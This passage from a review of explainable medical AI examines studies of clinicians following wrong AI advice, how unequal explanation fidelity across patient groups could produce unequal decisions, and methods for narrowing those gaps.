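The researchers did not test these differences for significance because the groups were too small. The clinicians who had used such tools still lost 9 points. They were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, so experience with AI may not explain why they lost less. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that physicians learn to question decisions, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants usually work under supervision and may be more inclined to agree with someone else's diagnosis. Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in the 2023 study, called for research on how to train clinicians to identify the limitations of AI. Neither experiment tested whether such training works.

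Time pressure could also matter, but online surveys are a poor way to study it. The 2025 survey took about 20 minutes for nine cases, and clinicians could stop and come back later. On a busy ward they would have less time to look at a heat map, so it might help even less. But responsibility for a real patient might make them more careful.

Another possible reason, which neither experiment examined, is that heat maps often look odd even when the model is right. For example, Saporta and colleagues' maps missed tubes and pacemakers that the model had detected. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and its map looks odd for 16 of those 20 but also for 24 of the other 80. A clinician who rejected every prediction with an odd map would reject 16 wrong predictions and 24 correct ones. With experience, clinicians could reasonably learn to ignore odd maps, and would then also ignore one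 that reveals a biased model.

### Wrong advice about X-rays

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse, but the label did not significantly affect anyone's accuracy.

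| Result on the two X-rays with wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These shares imply that radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong, and the other physicians 38% of the time. Both groups were right about 40 percentage points more often when the advice was correct.

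Gaube and colleagues call physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two X-rays are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being right on each X-ray, 25% would be wrong both times and 25% would be right both times. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39% wrong both times and 14% right both times. The actual figures are only slightly higher, so a general tendency to follow wrong advice explains them about as well as a division into gullible and critical doctors.

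Many physicians seem to have sensed a problem with the wrong advice. Radiologists rated it clearly lower in quality than the correct advice, other physicians rated it somewhat lower, and both groups were less confident in diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. They often accepted the advice despite their doubts.

The follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, left out wrong advice, partly because the researchers feared that, with only eight cases, it would lead participants to dismiss the adviser altogether. They still thought their participants would have failed to reject wrong advice, because physicians in the two experiments were about equally accurate when they saw correct advice without marks on the X-ray. This inference is weak, and it doesn't cover the effect of a mark that points to the wrong place. The researchers call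 for studies of explanations that accompany incorrect advice.

### Good explanations of wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of wrong advice and compared them with no explanation. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with the help of an AI that suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, not whether it was faithful to the model.

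Participants' average accuracy over all the X-rays was similar with the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together.

The written explanations were most misleading when they were clinically sound. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw them tended to agree with the AI. Across all such cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong suggestion with a written explanation than with no explanation.

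Heat maps helped clinicians only when their quality matched that of the suggestion. When a good map came with a wrong suggestion, or a bad map with a correct one, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. When the quality did match, showing a heat map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points. Clinicians can therefore use a bad explanation as a warning, at least under these conditions.

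This seems to conflict with the JAMA study, in which the biased predictions came with plainly bad heat maps that helped little. The difference may be that Kayser and colleagues' participants were more attentive. Unlike hospitals, the researchers asked them to rate how useful the explanation was for each X-ray, partly to make them engage with it, and doubled the pay of the top 20%. The explanations also slowed participants down, from an average of 36 seconds per X-ray without one to 43 seconds with text and a heat map.

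Participants liked written explanations best and heat maps least. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same model made all the suggestions. A hospital that let its staff choose the type of explanation might well end up with written ones, which made participants worst at catching errors.

### Did clinicians reject wrong advice more often?

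There is little evidence that explanations make clinicians reject wrong advice more often. In Chanda and colleagues' melanoma experiment, explanations did not significantly increase how often clinicians rejected wrong advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4's step-by-step arguments did not seem to help radiologists reject its wrong diagnoses.

Radiologists also made little use of errors in the explanation to spot wrong diagnoses. When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and the first was wrong, they followed it more often if its explanation was also wrong (80.0% of the time) than if the explanation was correct (63.3%). GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong for only 7 of the 20 patients, so one unusually misleading case could account for much of the difference.

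More recent work has varied how often the AI is wrong. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners use a conversational AI to diagnose 40 patients with lung disease. The AI presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Participants correctly diagnosed 97.5% of patients when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable. The explanation format made no significant difference.

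Accuracy was so high that no format could have raised it much. Participants could study each patient's records for up to 90 seconds before seeing the AI's answer, and then chose from only three diagnoses, so they could probably reject most wrong advice without any explanation. The experiment had no condition without explanations, and Chu and colleagues do not report how often participants rejected wrong advice.

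When the AI was less reliable, participants' trust in it fell from 4.66 to 2.72, and they took 14 seconds longer per patient. The increase was 28 seconds with decision trees, but only 9 with highlighted text and 6 with tables. Chu and colleagues suggest that participants spent the extra time checking the AI's recommendations. If so, some formats prompt more checking than others, but the checking did not produce a measurable difference in accuracy in this experiment.

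### What it takes to catch a biased model

An explanation helps a clinician catch a biased model's error only if the bias is visible in the explanation, the clinician recognizes it as a fault, and the clinician then rejects the prediction. Failures at each step add up. Suppose a biased model makes wrong predictions about 100 patients. The bias is visible in 80 of the explanations, clinicians recognize it in half of those, and they reject the prediction in three quarters of the cases where they recognize it. They will reject 30 of the 100 wrong predictions. If their own judgment is right 73% of the time, as in the JAMA study, about 22 of those 30 patients will get the correct diagnosis.

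The JAMA researchers made sure the heat maps showed the bias, so the maps must have failed at one of the later steps, but diagnostic accuracy alone can't show which. Some clinicians may not have looked at the map, some may have looked but seen nothing wrong, and others may have had doubts but followed the model anyway, as many of Gaube and colleagues' physicians seem to have done. A larger map might help the first group and training might help the second, but neither would do much for the third.

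Other kinds of experiment could separate them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* recorded where physicians looked while they treated six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis and received safe or unsafe AI recommendations. Eye tracking can identify clinicians who never look at the explanation, but it can't show how the others interpret it. Another approach is to keep the advice the same and make only the explanation wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this for 10 cases by shuffling the contributions in the list of factors behind an insulin dose, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians respond to a shuffled list as they do to a real one, they are not reading it critically.

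Faults are also harder to act on when the bias is systematic. A heat map centered on the collarbone gives a clinician reason to doubt one prediction. To protect the next patient over 80, the clinician would have to work out that the model is using patients' age, which may take several such patients, and then tell someone who can withdraw the model. In the JAMA study, each participant saw only three biased predictions.

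### When the heat map of a biased model looks normal

The age-biased model was unusually easy to catch because it relied on bones to diagnose a lung disease. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives a more realistic example. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that being female means a lower risk.

The heat map of such a model could look normal. On a chest X-ray, the shadow of breast tissue lies partly over the lower lungs, where doctors also look for fluid caused by heart failure. A model that used this shadow to recognize women might highlight the same area as a model that had found fluid. Grad-CAM might also not show the shadow. It discards evidence against a diagnosis, and in this model being female would be evidence against heart failure.

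The bias might also be impossible to see in any single explanation. Suppose a man and a woman have equally enlarged hearts, and the model gives him a score of 60 and her a score of 40. Both heat maps highlight the heart, as a cardiologist would expect. The bias is visible only when the two scores are compared, and the woman's doctor sees only hers. Even a perfectly faithful heat map would not show how much evidence patients in each group need to get the same score.

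If the model received sex or age as an input, a ranked list of factors would make the bias more visible, but the clinician might not recognize it as a fault. Age does raise the risk of pneumonia, so "age 84" at the top of the list would seem medically reasonable. The clinician cannot tell from the list whether the model gives age the right weight or far too much. A hospital's name or a zip code is much easier to recognize as a bad reason.

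People can also design explanations to conceal a model's bias.

Neither the JAMA study nor Kayser and colleagues tested a model that was biased by sex or age but produced normal-looking heat maps. The closest evidence is that participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when a clinically sound written explanation came with them. If the same holds for biased models, a sensible-looking explanation could leave a patient worse off than no explanation.

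## How unequal explanations could lead to unequal decisions

Some patient groups get less faithful explanations than others, and explanations can change how clinicians respond to wrong advice. If both happen in the same hospital, clinicians could make worse decisions for one group even when the model is equally accurate for all groups. The size of the difference depends on how often the model is wrong, how much the faithfulness of explanations differs between groups, and how much a faithful explanation helps clinicians correct the model's errors.

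### A worked example

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and its model makes a yes-or-no diagnosis that is right for 80% of each group. When the diagnosis is right, clinicians accept it 95% of the time. When it is wrong, they correct it 50% of the time if the explanation is faithful and 20% of the time if it is not. The explanations are faithful for 90% of patients in group A and 75% in group B.

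| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong advice corrected, faithful explanation | 90 of 180 | 75 of 150 |
| Wrong advice corrected, unfaithful explanation | 4 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 854 | 845 |

Group B gets nine fewer correct decisions per 1,000 patients. The 15-point fidelity gap shrinks to a 0.9-point gap in decisions because the explanations matter only for the 200 patients about whom the model is wrong. In general,

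gap in correct decisions = e × (F_A − F_B) × (c₁ − c₀)

e is the model's error rate, F_A and F_B are the explanation fidelity in groups A and B, and c₁ and c₀ are the shares of wrong advice that clinicians correct when explanations are faithful and unfaithful, respectively. In the example, the expression equals 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.009.

The difference between c₁ and c₀ is the least certain part. If clinicians correct wrong advice equally often with either kind of explanation, there is no gap between the groups. At a correction rate of 35%, for example, both would get 830 correct decisions. In the JAMA experiment with the age-biased model, heat maps recovered only 2.2 points of accuracy. If a faithful explanation raised the correction rate by 2 points, group B would lose fewer than one correct decision per 1,000 patients. If clinicians corrected every error with a faithful explanation and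 none with an unfaithful one, group B would lose 30.

A 15-point fidelity gap is also large compared with those in the medical data. LIME's fidelity differed by 1.4 points between men and women in intensive care, and a gap of that size would again lead to fewer than one extra wrong decision per 1,000 patients if everything else in the example stayed the same. Dai and colleagues' invented hospital is an extreme case because its explanations exposed the model's bad reasons for every man and hid them for every woman.

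A gap in the model's accuracy can easily matter more than a gap in explanation fidelity. If the model is right for only 75% of group B, clinicians accept about 712 of its 750 right predictions and correct about 106 of its 250 wrong ones. The total falls to about 819 correct decisions, 35 fewer than for group A. The two problems also make each other worse, because unfaithful explanations can do harm more often when the model makes more errors. Raising group B's fidelity to 90% would now add 11 correct decisions instead of nine.

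### Which predictions get the unfaithful explanations

The example spreads unfaithful explanations evenly over right and wrong predictions, but a real method might produce them more often for one than the other. If the 250 unfaithful explanations in group B cover all 200 patients the model gets wrong, clinicians correct only 40 of the errors, and the total is 800. If all 250 are for right predictions instead, clinicians correct 100 errors and the total is 860, which is better than group A's.

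Group B's average fidelity is 75% in both cases, so a hospital can't tell from the average alone whether the gap is harmless or leads to dozens fewer correct decisions. Auditors would have to measure fidelity separately for wrong predictions, which requires knowing the patients' actual diagnoses.

The example also assumes that explanations never affect how often clinicians accept correct advice. This assumption is unlikely to hold if explanations affect how much clinicians trust the model.

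### When a poor explanation helps

An unfaithful explanation may look odd and make clinicians suspicious. This helps the patient if it leads clinicians to reject a wrong diagnosis.

Suspicion has a cost, however, because clinicians will also reject some right advice. Suppose that unfaithful explanations raise the correction rate from 50% to 60% but lower the acceptance of right advice from 95% to 85%. With the original fidelity and 80% accuracy in both groups, the results are:

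| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 752 | 740 |
| Wrong advice corrected | 102 | 105 |
| Correct decisions | 854 | 845 |

The totals are the same as before, but the cause is different. Clinicians now catch slightly more errors in group B but lose more by rejecting good advice. Training them to be more skeptical might help in the first version of the example but would probably do harm in the second.

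Suspicion helps patients overall when

e × (rise in correction rate) > (1 − e) × (fall in acceptance rate)

Odd-looking explanations may make clinicians suspicious of a model, so that they correct more of its wrong outputs but accept fewer of its correct ones. If both rates change by 10 percentage points, the suspicion leads to more correct decisions overall only when the model is wrong more than half the time. If corrections rise by 40 points and acceptance falls by only 5, an error rate above 11% is enough. A patient group for which the model performs badly could therefore benefit from odd-looking explanations.

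However, unfaithful explanations can look correct. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, clinically sound written explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions. The harm or benefit to a group therefore depends on whether its unfaithful explanations are plausible, which fidelity scores do not measure.

### A simulation of law-school admissions

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated how fidelity gaps might affect decisions. In the simulation, an admissions officer sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation that may have low fidelity. The officer doesn't know the applicant's sex and admits people based only on how likely they seem to pass.

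The researchers set the average fidelity at 85% and varied how far fidelity for the worse-off sex fell below it, from 0 to 15 points. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a 15-point shortfall means 70% fidelity for one sex and 100% for the other. They ran the simulation 20 times and compared the accuracy of the officer's decisions about men and women. They grouped people by sex because men and women in the data pass the bar at equal rates, which makes accuracy a fair comparison.

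Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in decision accuracy. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that unfair explanations would cause over 200 wrong admissions or rejections among the more than 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year. That is about 3 per 1,000 applicants, the same order of magnitude as the 9 per 1,000 patients in the worked example.

Both calculations assume that explanations affect decisions, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The simulation took the officer's chances of deciding correctly from earlier user studies of a different, non-medical task. Neither those studies nor the simulation involved a clinician, a patient or a real admissions officer. The researchers also assumed the fidelity gaps between men and women. The gaps they had measured in the same law-student records were between races.

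Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation relies on strong assumptions, including that explanations anchor people's decisions, and call for studies with real users. The simulation still demonstrates that an officer who knows nothing about an applicant's group can treat groups unequally. A hospital could not prevent this kind of disparity just by hiding the patient's sex or race from the clinician.

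### Skin disease: four displays and two orders

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested real people on photos of light and dark skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint and may differ slightly from the published ones.

The study had two main experiments. In one, 623 lay people looked at photos of moles and judged whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. In the other, 153 primary care physicians gave up to three possible diagnoses for each photo. Most of their photos showed one of four conditions that physicians are known to diagnose less accurately on dark skin: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a type of skin lymphoma. Each participant assessed 12 photos, and half the photos in each experiment showed dark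 skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI).

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. All four showed the AI's prediction, and three added an explanation: a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photos, or a text by GPT-4V, an older language model that can read images. Some participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice, and the others saw the advice first and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

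The researchers sent GPT-4V the photo and another model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons behind that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the other model's calculations, so its explanation could match them only by coincidence. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to plausible reasons, not whether faithful explanations lead to better decisions than unfaithful ones.

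Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The physicians had a much harder task. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, rising by about 21 percentage points with it. The table shows the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | Lay people, all photos | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three diagnoses |
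|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photos | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the published study, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. The preprint's figures for the first diagnosis support this, but clinicians did best with heat maps when a correct answer in any of the three diagnoses counted. The evidence against written explanations is also weak. For the first diagnosis, the gain with written explanations was 8.1 points smaller than with the prediction alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger.

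The results for lay people are clearer. Written explanations made them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding a written explanation significantly widened the difference between how much correct advice helped and how much incorrect advice hurt.

### How an equally good explanation can widen a gap

The figures for lay people suggest that a display could increase inequality even if its explanations were equally good for every group. Suppose the AI is wrong for 20% of patients with light skin and 45% of patients with dark skin, and people respond to right and wrong advice as Xu and colleagues' lay participants did.

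| Display | Change for light skin (points) | Change for dark skin (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.0 | −1.8 | 5.8 |
| Written explanation | +6.5 | −2.1 | 8.6 |

The text makes people rely more on the AI, which helps the group for which the AI is usually right and slightly harms the other. This widens the gap by nearly 3 points, even though the text is equally persuasive for both groups, so comparing explanation quality between the groups would not reveal the problem.

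In the experiment, the AI was wrong about only 2 of every 12 photos, so written explanations produced the largest average gain. By the same arithmetic, these explanations would do worse than the prediction alone if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. A hospital or company that tests a display on a group for which the AI makes few errors could easily choose one that harms a group for which it makes many.

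### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

Wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. The preprint describes physicians as resilient, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI (biomedical informatics), calls their expertise a firewall. In this account, physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form their opinion.

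This may be right, but the experiment is poor evidence for it. Physicians working alone gave the right first diagnosis for only 11.5% of photos, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in accuracy. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

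Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong. The label is misleading for such a hard task, because many physicians could fit it without deferring to the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each photo would be wrong about both of two given photos 78% of the time.

The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, is somewhat more convincing. After adjustment for experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But greater skill would also make physicians less likely to misjudge all the photos that the AI got wrong, so part of the difference may reflect diagnostic ability rather than resistance to advice.

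Seeing the advice first did not significantly change final accuracy in either experiment. Among physicians, it increased the share of deferential participants most when the advice came with written explanations, a rise of 19 percentage points. The lead author, quoted by Columbia DBMI, described this as particularly strong deference. However, the preprint's supplement reports no significant difference between the two orders for physicians, so the result needs replication.

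One possible benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Physicians whose confidence matches their accuracy can better judge when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, which could help patients even if the first diagnosis is no better.

### The gap between skin tones

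Without AI, physicians were less accurate for dark skin than for light skin. The gap was smaller with AI, but the estimates are very uncertain.

| Physicians' accuracy, light minus dark skin | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4.6 | −0.4 to 9.5 |
| With AI | 2.9 | −2.0 to 7.9 |
| Change | −1.7 | −8.7 to 5.3 |

The preprint's discussion describes a reduction in disparity, with the accuracy gap between light and dark skin falling from 4.5 to 2.7 points. However, the data are compatible with a large reduction, no change or an increase. AI improved accuracy by 22.3 points for dark skin and 20.6 for light skin, and this benefit to both groups is much better established than any effect on the gap.

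Among lay people, the gap fell from a statistically significant 3.3 points to a non-significant 1.7 points, but the fall itself was not significant when tested directly.

The AI that physicians saw was also better than the one the researchers had built for this task. The model's average accuracy on the four main conditions was 47.8% (48.7% for light skin and 43.1% for dark skin), but Xu and colleagues chose the photos so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time and perform fairly across skin tones. This is a sensible way to test what a good, fair AI would do, but it doesn't show what would happen if physicians used this model on all their patients.

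### When a weaker model widened the gap

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and Daneshjou, 2024), primary care physicians working alone showed a similar gap between skin tones, according to Xu and colleagues. The gap shrank when they used an AI that was 84.0% accurate and grew when they used one that was 47.0% accurate.

The weaker AI was about as accurate as the model Xu and colleagues trained, although the two accuracy figures may not measure exactly the same thing. If a hospital used their model on unselected patients, the gap between skin tones might therefore grow, contrary to the main result.

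Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may be more likely to accept wrong predictions in difficult cases, such as photos of dark skin. If so, a less accurate model would widen the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin, even if the model's error rate were the same for both. Suppose physicians always accept right advice, but correct 40% of wrong advice for light skin and only 20% for dark skin. The gap is then 20% of the model's error rate, or 3.2 percentage points with an 84% accurate model and 10.6 points with a 47% accurate model.

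This mechanism doesn't require any difference in the explanations. It could also mean that expertise protects physicians better with some patients than with others. A physician might know exactly how Lyme disease looks on light skin and have seen it only a few times on dark skin. That physician could then check the AI's explanation critically for a light-skinned patient and learn from it for a dark-skinned one. Xu and colleagues' comparison of lay people, students and physicians fits this idea, but their analysis of wrong advice does not separate light skin from dark skin.

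### What would isolate the effect of explanations

Neither dermatology study assigned better explanations to one skin tone than to the other. Any gap in physicians' accuracy could come from their training, the AI's errors, the explanations or a combination of these. The studies are relevant to whether AI advice changes disparities, but they can't show how much unequal explanation quality contributes.

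Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate each explanation for how accurately it described the photo and how well it supported a diagnosis. In the preprint, they analyze these ratings by display and by whether the AI was right, but not by skin tone. Every photo has a skin-tone label, so other researchers could compare the ratings by skin tone if the shared study data include them.

The quality of the explanations could differ by skin tone for two reasons. Redness is often harder to see on dark skin, so a text explanation that cites it may describe some patients poorly. The similar-photo display also had fewer good candidates for dark skin, which made up only 13% of the expert-labeled images in the training collection. Because it always showed two photos with the patient's skin tone and one with the opposite tone, it may have shown weaker matches for patients with dark skin. The ratings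 would measure only whether the explanations were clinically correct, not whether they were faithful to the model.

The analysis by rating is also weak evidence on whether explanation quality changes physicians' decisions. When the AI was right, the estimated gain with highly rated heat maps was 60 points larger than with highly rated texts (interval 29 to 91 points). That is implausibly large for the effect of a display, and it may come from a small number of highly rated heat maps. Lay people relied on written explanations even when the ratings were low. When the AI was right but its explanation had a low rating, text improved their accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than the other two kinds of explanation did.

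A direct test would keep the patients and the AI's advice the same and randomly vary only the fidelity of the explanation. Researchers could make the faithful heat maps from the working model and the unfaithful ones from a copy with randomized weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did to test attribution methods. They would have to check that the two sets of maps look equally plausible, because otherwise any difference in clinicians' decisions could be due to the maps' appearance rather than their fidelity.

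The worked example shows why this would be more practical than waiting for a disparity to appear in hospital records. The table shows roughly how many decisions each side of the comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, if all decisions are independent.

| Comparison | Difference to detect | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions, group A and group B | 85.4% and 84.5% correct | 25,000 |
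| Only wrong advice, group A and group B | 47% and 42.5% corrected | 1,900 |
| Only wrong advice, faithful and unfaithful explanations | 50% and 20% corrected | 40 |

A real study would need more decisions than this because each clinician makes many of them and the effect of fidelity is probably smaller than in the example. If faithful explanations raised the correction rate only from 45% to 50%, the last comparison would need about 1,600 decisions of each kind. That is still feasible for an online experiment. Kayser and colleagues, for instance, collected 6,800 judgments from 85 participants.

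Such an experiment should include both right and wrong advice, because an explanation that makes clinicians suspicious can help when the advice is wrong and hurt when it is right. It should also include enough patients from each group to test whether clinicians' response to the same explanation depends on the patient's group. If physicians rely more on explanations when a disease looks unfamiliar to them, an unfaithful explanation could harm a patient with dark skin more than one with light skin, even if unfaithful explanations are equally common in both groups.

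## Ways to reduce the gaps and the harm from them

Developers can sometimes narrow a fidelity gap without changing the model, by fitting the explanation differently. They can also retrain the model or change how its output is displayed to clinicians. Some researchers would stop showing clinicians post-hoc explanations altogether.

### Refitting the explanation

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to make LIME fairer with a technique known as Just Train Twice:

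1. Fit the surrogate to the altered copies of the patient's record as usual.
2. Find the copies for which the surrogate and the model give different yes-or-no answers.
3. Multiply the weights of those copies by a constant and fit the surrogate again.

The copies are artificial and belong to no patient group, so developers can't simply give one group's copies more weight. Just Train Twice needs no group labels, but it helps a group only if the surrogate makes more mistakes on copies of that group's records.

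Refitting narrowed LIME's gap for neural networks on the income, law-school and intensive-care data, but not on the reoffending data. Balagopalan and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement only on the income data, and only at the 10% level. A gap of 1 to 2 points remained on that data. For logistic regressions, the gaps were already small and refitting made little difference.

Fitting a straight line a second time cannot make it follow a curve. For the patient with a potassium level of 4, predicted risk rises if potassium goes either up or down, but LIME gives potassium a score of zero. Giving more weight to the copies with high potassium would make the score positive, and the explanation would then be wrong about low potassium.

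Balagopalan and colleagues tried rebalancing the data used to fit a single decision tree that imitates a model for everyone. They copied randomly chosen records from the smaller groups until every group was the same size, then fitted the tree to the enlarged data. This did not help on most datasets. On the intensive-care records, it looked promising when the tree imitated the neural network, but it substantially widened the gap between groups when the tree imitated the logistic regression. Copied records add no new information about a group, and the group with the worst explanations is often not the smallest.

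Balancing the groups in the model's own training data also had mixed effects. The decision tree's AUROC gap shrank for the intensive-care logistic regression but rose from 5.8 to 10.8 points for the law-school neural network.

Some settings can close a gap without improving the explanations. When Balagopalan and colleagues set LIME to draw its copies very far from the patient's record, the surrogate matched the model for nearly every patient, so the gap almost disappeared. But they checked the match only at the patient's own record. A surrogate fitted to distant copies may be a poor guide to how the model's prediction would change if the patient's lactate were slightly higher, which is what a clinician would want to know.

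### Choosing the best version for the worst-served group

A developer who tries only to minimize the gap may end up with worse explanations for everyone. Suppose three versions of an explanation method have these levels of fidelity:

| Version | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 80% | 16 |
| 2 | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| 3 | 93% | 86% | 7 |

Version 2 has no gap, but both groups would be better off with either of the others. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest choosing the version with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group, which here is version 3. When they used this rule to choose the settings in their own experiments, overall fidelity did not change significantly. The rule seems sensible but needs a reliable fidelity estimate for each group. If group B has only 30 patients, the difference between 80% and 86% is two patients.

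A simpler remedy for short lists is to add a line showing the combined effect of the inputs left out. In the earlier sepsis example, the top three factors explained 0.45 of the man's 0.50 rise in risk but only 0.25 of the woman's. A fourth line, "all other inputs: +0.25", would show her doctor that the three factors account for only half of the rise. The software can already calculate this number, because SHAP scores add up to the full rise. Developers would have to test whether clinicians notice the line and respond to it.

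### Training a fairer model

The gaps in the 2022 audit tended to be largest where the model itself treated groups most differently, so Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to make the models fairer. They trained each neural network against an adversary, a second model trained to identify a person's group from the network's predictions and the true outcomes. The network learns to predict the outcome while making the group as hard as possible for the adversary to identify.

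On the intensive-care records, the gap between the percentages of men and women flagged by the network fell from 2.0 points to 0.6, and the network's accuracy did not fall. The decision tree's gap in agreement fell only from 2.0 points to 1.6, while its AUROC gap rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

The law-school result looks much better, with the tree's gap falling from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the adversary was not the only change. The original network was trained on an artificially even mix of passes and failures, and the fairer one on the real mix. With the real mix and no adversary, the gap was already down to 3.9 points. The fairer network was also much worse at telling passes from failures, with an AUROC of 62.4% compared with 82.9% for the original, and a model that treats nearly everyone the same is easy to explain to both groups but not very useful.

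### How large differences can cancel out

A model can also produce similar scores for two groups while using different evidence for each. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, show how this happens in an image network whose final layer is linear. The earlier layers turn the image into D features, z₁ to z_D. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant b:

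s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D + b

The contribution of feature k is therefore φₖ = wₖzₖ. Now take all the patients with the same true diagnosis, and compare one group's average with the average for everybody. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and b is the same for every patient, so it drops out:

Δ(score) = Δφ₁ + Δφ₂ + … + Δφ_D

The group's gap in average score is the sum of its gaps in the features' contributions, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. Suppose that among patients with melanoma, the first feature adds 0.4 more to women's scores than to the average patient's, and the second adds 0.4 less. The gap in scores is 0, although the gaps in contributions add up to 0.8 if we ignore their signs.

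This balance may be fragile. If the hospital bought a new camera that halved the second feature for every patient, that feature's gap would shrink to −0.2, and women with melanoma would score 0.2 higher than average. An audit of scores from the old camera would not have revealed this risk.

Özbulak and colleagues measure the effect with a cancellation ratio:

C = 1 − |Δ(score)| / (|Δφ₁| + … + |Δφ_D|)

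The ratio is 1 − 0/0.8 = 1 with the old camera and 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 0.67 with the new one. A model with a large gap in scores and no cancellation has a ratio of zero, so a low ratio is not good in itself.

### Penalizing differences in contributions

To reduce cancellation, Özbulak and colleagues added to the training objective a penalty that grows with the contribution gaps. They combined it with each of three existing penalties that depend only on the model's output. They trained 960 models in all, on photos of skin lesions (comparing men and women) and on eye scans for glaucoma (comparing Asian, Black and white patients).

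The table shows the equalized odds difference, in percentage points. It measures how far a model is from equalized odds, and lower is better.

| Task | Output penalty | Output penalty only | With contribution penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | MeanEodd | 5.52 | 4.20 | 23.9% |
| Skin lesions | Fairret | 5.90 | 3.79 | 35.8% |
| Skin lesions | DiffEodd | 5.99 | 3.67 | 38.7% |
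| Glaucoma | MeanEodd | 8.30 | 6.09 | 26.5% |
| Glaucoma | Fairret | 8.34 | 7.17 | 14.0% |
| Glaucoma | DiffEodd | 7.20 | 6.55 | 9.0% |

The reductions of 9.0% to 38.7% equal 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy, averaged over ill and healthy patients, changed by no more than 0.4 points. The cancellation ratio fell in all six comparisons, from a range of 0.63–0.83 to a range of 0.29–0.46.

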